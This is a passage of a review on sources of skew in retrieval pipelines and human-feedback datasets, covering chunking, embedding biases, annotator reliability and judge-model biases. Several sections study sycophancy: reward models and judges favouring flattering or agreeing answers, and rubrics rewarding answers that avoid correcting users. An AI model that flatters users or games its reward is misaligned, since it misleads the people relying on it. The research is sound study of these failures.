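Engineers usually delete text they expect to be useless for search, but they disagree about which text that is. The pipeline in *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (2026) deletes references, acknowledgments, ethics statements and funding disclosures from scientific articles, but extracts tables of chemical data. The pipeline in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) removes only reference lists and tables, because the researchers considered tables a poor fit for semantic search.

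If both pipelines processed the same drug trial, the first index would not show who paid for the trial, and the second would lack the table of results. The second team compared raw and cleaned texts word by word and looked at images of the pages. Such checks can confirm that the software deleted only what the team intended, but not that the team was right to remove it.

The software that reads PDF files also affects which information is kept. *AccurateRAG* (2025) combines two tools because one preserves tables but introduces occasional typos, while the other produces cleaner text but loses table structure. If the logistics company lists its accepted foreign certificates in a table, the system could answer a recruiter's question about them with one tool but not with the other.

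### Chunking

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked whether answers survive chunking. The test used 500 questions and 20,958 paragraphs. Software split the paragraphs into chunks without overlap and discarded any chunk of 20 tokens or fewer. With chunks of 80 tokens, 23 questions lost their answer before any search took place. That number fell to 14, 9 and 3 with chunks of 100, 120 and 140 tokens.

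Muthyam attributes the losses to short leftovers that the filter discarded and to chunk boundaries that separated answers from their context. Larger chunks lost fewer answers overall, but they can lose text that smaller chunks keep. At a chunk size of 80, a 95-token paragraph has 15 tokens left over, which the filter deletes, while at 100 the paragraph stays whole. A 115-token paragraph loses its last 15 tokens at a chunk size of 100 but nothing at 80. Two teams that differ only in chunk size will therefore delete different sentences.

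In *Adaptive Chunking*, de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026) argue that no single way of splitting text suits every document. They used 33 PDFs of 523 to 391,660 tokens each, on legal, technical and social science topics. Their software splits each document in four ways and keeps the version that scores best on five measures, such as whether paragraphs and tables stay whole. Splitting by page scored best for 48% of the documents, and a method that looks for natural breaks, with chunks of up to 1,100 tokens, scored best for 42%.

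With the adaptive chunks, GPT-4.1 answered 65 of 99 questions. With either of two common methods, it answered 49 and otherwise replied that it did not know. Its answers were also more accurate with the adaptive chunks.

However, the adaptive method also merged tiny fragments and split oversized chunks, which the two common methods did not. Without that step, a nearly empty fragment can take one of the top-k places. The researchers did not test their best single method on the 99 questions, although it scored almost as well as the adaptive one on the five measures (90.7% against 91.1%). Much of the gain may therefore come from correcting chunk sizes rather than from choosing a method for each document.

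Splitting at sentence boundaries may be enough for ordinary prose. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, compared chunking methods using search questions on Wikipedia. Chunks that respected sentence boundaries did better than fixed-length ones. They also did as well as chunks that grouped sentences by meaning, as long as the model received no more than about 5,000 tokens. Overlap between chunks gave no measurable benefit, and a 20% overlap makes the index 1.25 times as large. Muthyam did not test overlap, which might have saved some of the answers lost at chunk boundaries.

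None of these studies measured whether chunking disadvantages some kinds of document, but it is reasonable to infer that it can. If software splits each section separately, a filter that removes short leftover chunks will cut more from a document with many short sections than from a continuous one, because each section can end in a leftover. At 1,000 tokens per chunk, the longest PDF in the *Adaptive Chunking* collection would have about 392 chunks and the shortest would have one, so the longest would have many more chances to reach the top ten. If the logistics company added a one-page objection from the staff committee to an index containing a 300-page handbook, the objection might rarely appear in the results unless a question closely matched its wording.

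### What embedding models favour

Even identical chunks can rank differently under different embedding models. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, investigated which features of a text raise its score. They started with Wikipedia passages in which people had marked facts, such as where a person was born, and turned the facts into questions. For each test they built 250 pairs of texts that differed in one feature. Both texts in each of these pairs contained the answer:

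| Preference | Text that scored higher | Text that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | The sentence with the answer, alone | The same sentence followed by other sentences from the passage |
| Early mentions | The answer sentence placed first | The same sentence placed later |
| Repeated names | The answer sentence and two more that mention the name | The answer sentence and two that do not |
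| Literal matches | The name in the same form as in the question | Another form of the name |

The preference for repeated names was weaker than the other three. In a separate test, most of the models gave a higher score to a text that contained the answer than to one that only mentioned the name, but the difference was often smaller than the effect of these surface features. The version of Contriever trained without relevance labels scored the text without the answer higher.

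The researchers suggest that short texts do well because an embedding model compresses a whole chunk into one list of numbers, so unrelated sentences dilute the answer. If so, chunking would affect embedding, because chunk boundaries determine what surrounds a sentence and how near the start of the chunk it comes.

The paper measures each preference with a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. For literal matches, it reports 14.4 for a later version of Contriever and 16.6 for a model called Dragon+. Dividing by √250 gives average advantages of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal curve, the text with the matching name would score higher in about 82% and 85% of the pairs.

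Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these preferences could outweigh the presence of an answer. One text repeated the name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other placed the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. For a question about who published a video game, for example, the first text repeated the game's title and mentioned its mixed reviews, while the second named the publisher in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town. Each of the eight models scored the text with the answer higher in between 1 and 20 of the 250 pairs (0.4% to 8.0%).

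The choice of text strongly affected the language model's accuracy. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the text that contained the answer. With the preferred text, it was slightly less accurate than with no text at all, partly because it sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information. When the researchers added a false answer to the preferred text, that text still ranked above the one with the correct answer in every pair and made GPT-4o much less accurate.

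These texts are deliberately awkward, so the under-10% result does not estimate how often searches fail. On a standard set of real search questions, the study's best model found 75% of the relevant passages in its top ten results. Still, splitting long documents can produce chunks somewhat like these texts. If a recruiter asks whether a foreign certificate counts, a short notice headed "Foreign certificates" that tells applicants to contact the office might outrank an annex that accepts "qualifications obtained abroad" in one sentence halfway through a chunk.

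### Rewriting the question

Many systems use a language model to reword a question before searching. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested in *Masking or Mitigating?* whether this weakens the four preferences. Averaged across six embedding models, simple rewording cut the t-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. It worked better overall than more elaborate methods, but the preference for short texts remained strong.

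Rewording barely helped when the preferences were combined. In the test that set them against the answer, one model's success rate rose from 2.0% to 3.6%, and two others did not improve. Goyal and colleagues attribute part of the apparent improvement to noise. A t-statistic can halve because the average preference halves, or because the scores vary twice as much around the same average. After rewording, the scores depended more on repeated words and on the answer's position.

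A method called HyDE did better on the combined test. It uses a language model to write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for text similar to that passage. The same embedding model's success rate rose from 2% to 20%, and to 26% when the researchers first trained the language model on the document behind each question. The 26% figure is less useful in practice because developers of a real system can't tell in advance which document a question will need. HyDE also strengthened some of the individual preferences, so developers would have to test it with their own embedding model.

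### The dispute over machine-written text

Several studies have found that embedding models rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is low for fluent, conventional writing, and it is usually lower for machine-written text than for human writing.

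Researchers had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the wording is). Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which an embedding model scored as more relevant. On three collections, the correlations between average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and average score were all below −0.8. The researchers' theoretical explanation is that many embedding models begin as language models and that, under simplifying assumptions, changes that make a text easier to predict also raise its relevance score.

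To estimate the effect of perplexity more directly, Wang and colleagues used a two-stage regression that relies on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. With only two kinds of author, the method amounts to a ratio:

effect of perplexity = (average score of machine text − average score of human text) / (average perplexity of machine text − average perplexity of human text)

If machine text scores higher and has lower perplexity, the ratio is negative regardless of what caused the higher score. The method works only if authorship affects scores through perplexity alone, but machine text may also differ from human text in length or vocabulary. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of model and collection, but in only one of the six combinations that used a collection of scientific papers.

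Two 2026 papers trace the preference to the data used to train embedding models. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, followed the same kinds of model through different training. MS MARCO, the most common training set, contains search questions with passages labelled relevant. The table shows how often Contriever's top result was the relevant human passage or its machine-written version:

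| Contriever's training | Scientific claims: human | Scientific claims: machine | Search questions: human | Search questions: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human text from the same collection | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Machine-written version of that text | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

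The same model could favour either source, depending on its training. The pattern did not always hold, as another model trained on MS MARCO slightly favoured human text on the search questions. But Contriever's reversal is hard to explain if the preference is built into such models.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 models on 14 datasets. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, although some of the differences were not significant. General-purpose models varied widely. BCE favoured human text on 12 datasets, while GTE favoured machine text on 13. Two teams could therefore get opposite skews from the same chunks by choosing different embedding models.

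The researchers attribute the preference for machine text to the labels in MS MARCO, where passages marked relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a model that learns these features as signs of relevance will also favour machine text. When the researchers chose training examples so that relevant and irrelevant passages were more alike in style, the average preference shrank from −0.097 to −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, but search quality also fell.

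In this account, perplexity can still be one of the features that a model learns from the labels, but its measured role is small. Across 57.6 million question-document pairs, its correlation with relevance scores was between −0.033 and −0.021. Xion and Nejdl found that the more predictable passage scored higher about half the time, as expected by chance. They measured perplexity by attaching part of an older language model to each embedding model, and that combination may not measure it well after further training.

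The evidence for training data as the cause is stronger because changing the data reversed the preference. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out other causes, and changing the training examples also changes their difficulty. Length is a less likely explanation, since the models trained on relevance labels still favoured machine text after the researchers made it longer than the human text.

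The proposed corrections also need testing on each collection. Wang and colleagues subtract the estimated effect of perplexity from every score. On the scientific papers, one model had treated the two sources almost equally, and this correction made it clearly favor human text. Huang and colleagues instead remove the component of each embedding that separates machine text from human text. On five datasets, this reduced the average preference to between 10% and 67% of its original level.

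### Who appears to be asking

The results can also depend on how the user writes. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested five embedding models and a keyword search on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning sources. A language model wrote pairs of questions about the same story, one from each political side. In a pair about a higher minimum wage, the left-leaning question emphasised poverty and the right-leaning one emphasised job losses.

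Every system returned more articles that matched the question's politics, but the differences were small. For each version of a question, the researchers subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. The results for the two versions differed by 0.023 to 0.045, on a scale from −2 to 2. This is equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in roughly every four to nine searches.

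Some of these gaps may reflect ordinary relevance, because a question about job losses requires different facts from a question about poverty. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in vocabulary, but that adjustment does not account for the different facts each question requires. With real questions from Reddit, the gaps for two of the five embedding models were no longer significant after a similar adjustment.

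The results of a second test on health questions are harder to explain by relevance. Tang and colleagues used software to rewrite 4,999 questions with features of African American Language, a variety of English, and searched 112,165 doctors' replies for each question's original answer. Every system ranked that answer lower on average for the rewritten questions. Each search scored 1 if the answer came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average score fell by 0.023 to 0.051, equivalent to the answer slipping from first to second place in about 5% to 10% of searches.

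The software produced some unnatural sentences, which probably exaggerated the effect. The gaps were larger with real questions, but those came from different patients with different problems. Translating the questions into mainstream English did not close the gap. With the screening tool, two recruiters who need the same rule might receive different chunks because of how they write, although the study did not test workplace documents.

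### Ranking and the cut-off

Developers can replace the embedding search with a keyword search, but that does not guarantee less skew. In the tests with generated questions, keyword search had one of the largest political gaps (0.043) and one of the smallest gaps between varieties of English (0.024). Developers can also combine the two. De Moura Júnior and colleagues took 50 chunks from each search and used another model to choose the best ten. Muthyam tried a second ranking based on embeddings and found little effect, perhaps because it relied on nearly the same information as the first.

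In theory, a small advantage in similarity matters less when the cut-off, k, is higher, because the system retrieves more chunks. Neither Muthyam nor Bennani and Moslonka measured skew, but both found that extra text can make answers worse. When Muthyam raised k from 2 to 5, the share of searches that found the right paragraph rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, but the share of exactly correct answers peaked at 48.1% with three chunks and fell to 36.7% with five.

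That drop may not apply to current systems. Muthyam used a small, older language model with a limit of 512 tokens and placed the question after the chunks, so long prompts may have lost part of the question. Bennani and Moslonka used a newer model with 8 billion parameters and found a milder decline of about 4–5% in answer quality between 2,500 and 10,000 tokens of retrieved text. But with only 500 tokens, the model declined to answer about 30% of the questions, compared with 11% at 10,000. A strict cut-off can therefore leave users without an answer. Loosening it allows more documents to influence the answer and somewhat lowers its quality.

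## What feedback datasets record, and from whom

Developers who collect preference data choose the prompts, the candidate answers that people compare, and the people who compare them, along with their instructions. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(answers A and B, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and both answers)

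Skew can enter a feedback dataset through the prompts, the responses or the labels. If recruiters using the screening tool choose between two draft assessments of each applicant, the prompts depend on who applied that month, and the drafts depend on the current model. The labels depend on which recruiters were on duty and what they understood "better" to mean.

Public datasets differ on all three choices. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic, and LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the PRISM dataset, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

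| Dataset | Prompts | Candidate answers | People who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | From crowdworkers acting as users | Samples from language models | 115 crowdworkers |
| LMArena | Visitors' own | Usually from two different models | The same visitors |
| PRISM | Participants' own, many about values or controversies | Up to four, from a pool of 21 models | 1,500 paid participants |
| Community Alignment | Some preset, some the annotators' own | Four, most of them from a request for diverse answers | 3,603 annotators in five countries |

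The prompts can affect which model looks best. PRISM's participants held some conversations about controversial subjects and others about anything they liked. A small open model called Zephyr ranked highly in the controversial conversations but not in the others, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

### Why the candidate answers must differ

Annotators cannot show that they prefer something nobody offers them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to choose between an apple and a banana. The Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between two rewards matters, makes the point exact. Suppose that an answer's reward is

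r = w × f + everything else

where f is 1 if the answer mentions religious faith and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much annotators value such a mention. The gap between two answers then contains w × (f_A − f_B). If both answers in every pair mention faith, or neither does, this term is always zero, and w = 5 fits the labels exactly as well as w = −5. Hiring more annotators, or more careful ones, would not help.

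Real datasets come close to this. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and found that their choices varied widely within every country. They also gave the prompts to 21 language models, and in English all of them leaned towards secular rather than traditional values, and towards self-expression rather than economic and physical security. On average, four independent samples from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

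PRISM's answers came from many models, but this did not solve the problem. The researchers relabelled the answers to always favour one chosen value, yet fine-tuning a model on them barely moved it towards that value. Telling a single model to write four answers representing diverse values worked better. The share of answer sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with a security-minded answer to 53%, and models fine-tuned on such sets learned the chosen value.

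Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which its candidate answers differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer is chosen. How the answers are produced strongly affects what a dataset can measure. PRISM's answers differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage with a subject, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend something cheap or luxurious.

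Even when answers do differ, the difference may appear only on prompts where it is irrelevant. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues found that the prompts for these answers had little to do with the environment. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to give lower scores to any answer that emphasises sustainability, even when the user asked about it. The screening tool could have the same problem if its drafts mentioned foreign certificates only for jobs that require no certificate. Recruiters would sensibly reject those drafts, and the tool might learn to avoid mentioning foreign certificates.

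### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues used software to find recurring differences between the answers in seven datasets, and estimated how each one changed the win rate when length stayed the same. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
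| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversy | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The change is the difference in win rate between pairs where one answer has the feature and pairs where the other does. If the answers are otherwise evenly matched, a drop of 31 points means refusals win about 35% of the time. Many of those refusals were correct. When the researchers read the pairs with the clearest refusals, they found toxic requests that one model had refused and the other had often fulfilled, and most voters chose the unsafe answer. Annotators for HH-RLHF, by contrast, preferred answers that refused such requests.

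Developers often combine datasets, which can hide a conflict like this one. Suppose refusals win 35% of comparisons in one dataset and 57% in another, roughly what the LMArena and HH-RLHF figures imply. An equal mixture gives 46%, which is close to indifference and describes neither group. If three quarters of the pairs come from the first dataset, the figure is about 40%, so choosing the proportions also sets a policy on refusals. The reward model might also learn to distinguish the two kinds of conversation and favour refusals only for prompts that resemble HH-RLHF's.

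Movva and colleagues also found that flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Annotators within a single dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would learn to score lists higher, even for users who share that minority's preference.

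All these figures are correlations. Answers with headings, for example, may also be better organised, and voters may be rewarding the organisation. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices. A small reward model that they trained on LMArena's data chose the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 of the pairs with the clearest refusals, it scored 46.2%. But how a chatbot trained on the same data would behave also depends on the starting model, the strength of the training and any other data the developer uses.

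### Whether people reward agreement

The theory of sycophancy depends on how often annotators prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

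In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, objecting to many readers' conclusion that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On 299 examples, the model's judgement of whether an answer's agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

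| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and conclude that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Their own breakdown supports this only in part:

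| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people rewarded agreement less when the user was wrong about a moral question, but on LMArena they rewarded it most in those cases. As the stakes of the subject rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on LMArena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

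The small overall gap in Community Alignment has two causes. In 70% of its pairs the two answers agreed with the user equally, so the dataset can measure little about agreement. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other datasets. (Several of the paper's authors also helped to build Community Alignment.)

A preference of 59 to 41 is more worrying than "weak" suggests, because in theory a preference of only 55 to 45 can more than triple the rate of flattery. The figures are not directly comparable, since real answers differ in many other ways and many of the users' claims were correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. They could not check this because they trained no model on these human labels.

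In *PRISM-X*, a newer experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that people reward sycophancy. They invited 530 of PRISM's participants back to talk to four models and rate them from 0 to 100. Each extra point of sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, holding length and three other traits constant. Specific advice had about twice the effect, at 4.88 points. A model scored sycophancy based on excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery, but the researchers did not separately label whether each user was right.

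The studies therefore differ less in the size of the effect they found than in how they interpret it. All three found that people reward agreement somewhat. Developers need to know how strongly people prefer agreement in pairs where the user is wrong. This varies so much between datasets that no general figure can replace checking their own data.

### Who the annotators are

HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each, so one person's habits can affect a noticeable share of the data. The dataset does not show who made each comparison, which makes such habits hard to find.

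PRISM links ratings to the people who gave them. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The participants described their backgrounds and values, held 8,011 conversations with the models, and rated the answers without guidelines on what a good answer was.

Women and non-binary participants talked about gender more than men did, and older participants talked more about elections and travel. Model rankings also varied by region. One of Google's models ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants were very noisy.

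The researchers tested whether the choice of raters matters to everyone else. They drew groups of Americans at random, let each group choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Small groups often chose worse models. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. All-white groups of 100 did worse than representative groups for people who were not white but slightly better for the population as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white groups.

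No choice of raters would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared with three others. This is a reason not to treat "human preference" as one quantity, but it does not show which group's preferences a developer should follow.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked through one online platform, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models' answers were limited to about 50 words, so the ratings show little about long ones.

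### Whether a person would choose the same answer again

People may disagree with each other because their values differ, but they also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged identical pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

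A simple model gives an estimate of the noise this implies. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, the chance of picking the same side twice is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the person's usual preference. For slight preferences, p is about 0.7. These figures are rough because there were only ten participants, and the model leaves out ties.

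People's general wishes for an AI appear steadier than their judgements of particular conversations. In PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, participants were shown the instructions they had written for an ideal AI two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. But when the same people rated and ranked four conversations in one sitting, the two methods produced the same favourite only 69% of the time.

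In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average harm ratings rose.

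Drawing on decades of research into opinion surveys, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no genuine preference to record. They examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM and judged that 25 reflected no real attitude, 14 reflected a judgement made up on the spot, four came from faults such as careless reading, and only one reflected a genuine preference.

Other explanations are possible. PRISM's participants rated up to four answers side by side, so a plain greeting could deserve a higher score beside three poor replies than beside three good ones. In PluriHarms, people who rate almost everything as very harmful have little room to be inconsistent, which may partly explain why the consistent raters were harsher. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some noise, and a person who chooses an answer 75% of the time can reasonably be said to prefer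 it weakly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this last point for some ratings, and say nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

Random inconsistency matters less as a dataset grows, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that annotators' stress could cause errors that don't cancel out. If stressful working conditions push many annotators towards the same sort of answer, the reward model will learn an average of their usual preferences and their preferences under stress. Suppose stress makes people choose comforting answers 10 percentage points more often, and half the labels come from people under stress. The dataset will then overstate the preference for comfort by 5 points, no matter how many labels it contains. Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal the problem if they all worked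 under the same conditions.

This is still a hypothesis. The paper contains predictions and a plan for testing them, but no measurements. Most public evidence of strain among such workers is about people who label harmful content, not people who compare ordinary answers.

### When a model does the judging

Many developers replace annotators with a judge model, a language model that compares or scores answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the cost of one comparison at about $0.05 for GPT-4, a fifteenth of the cost for a person. In an early example of bias in a judge model, they also found that on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one.

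Newer judges differ from people and from one another. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared four open models with 102 researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when it had one standard deviation more of each feature relative to its rival:

| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
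|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models gave more weight to varied sources than the researchers did, even though only the researchers could open the sources. Skywork penalised extra citations far more heavily than the other models or the researchers did. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork hardly did, perhaps because it was the only one trained specifically as a judge. Adding an instruction against length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's decisions. Switching from one judge to another may therefore change the training signal as much as hiring different annotators.

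Judge models can also be wrong about what a particular user wants. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared ordinary answers with ones that drew on stored facts about the user. With standard instructions, users preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the ordinary one 42%, with the rest tied. Judge models chose the personalised answer substantially more often. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o role-played each participant and ranked the same conversations. Its overall scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with people's, but it identified a given person's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was also much more sensitive than people to each model's position on the screen.

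Developers often give a judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, to make its verdicts more objective, but some preferences remain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family even when the criteria are objective, and that small changes in a rubric's wording alter verdicts on safety. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that some favoured the scores listed first in a rubric, while others favoured those listed last.

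A rubric can also reward something its author did not intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

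The researchers trained a small Llama model with 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and with 20 others that favoured the opposite of each value. The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so a developer cannot tell from a value's positive-sounding name which effect its rubric will have.

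## Training experiments: from chosen data to model behaviour

A skew in a dataset matters only if training passes it on to the model. To check this, researchers either test trained models on answers that differ in one feature or train models themselves, changing one part of the training setup at a time. Their results also point to sources of skew that an audit of the labels would miss, such as the model that training starts from.

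### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models for five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote every answer to contain more of it. It then rewrote those versions to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

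The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. These models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people. The reward models and people both chose the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Three commercial models acting as judges had a different weakness, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

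The training data partly explain these gaps. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. Yet people disliked jargon when little else differed between the answers. Jargon in the training data may have appeared alongside something people valued, such as expert knowledge, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself.

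Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their data, but the rates alone do not prove this. When two answers are otherwise alike, even a tiny reward for lists decides nearly every pair, so a rate of 89.5% shows that the preference is consistent but not that it is strong.

To correct the reward models, the researchers added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature produced the following changes, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

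| Feature | How often reward models chose it | How often they contradicted people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

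The reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Each added pair trains a reward model to avoid a feature, which helps only if the model had favoured that feature more than people do. The models had not done so for lists or sycophancy, so a developer would need to measure people's preferences before adding such pairs. The researchers did not use the corrected reward models to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

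### Length bias in both directions

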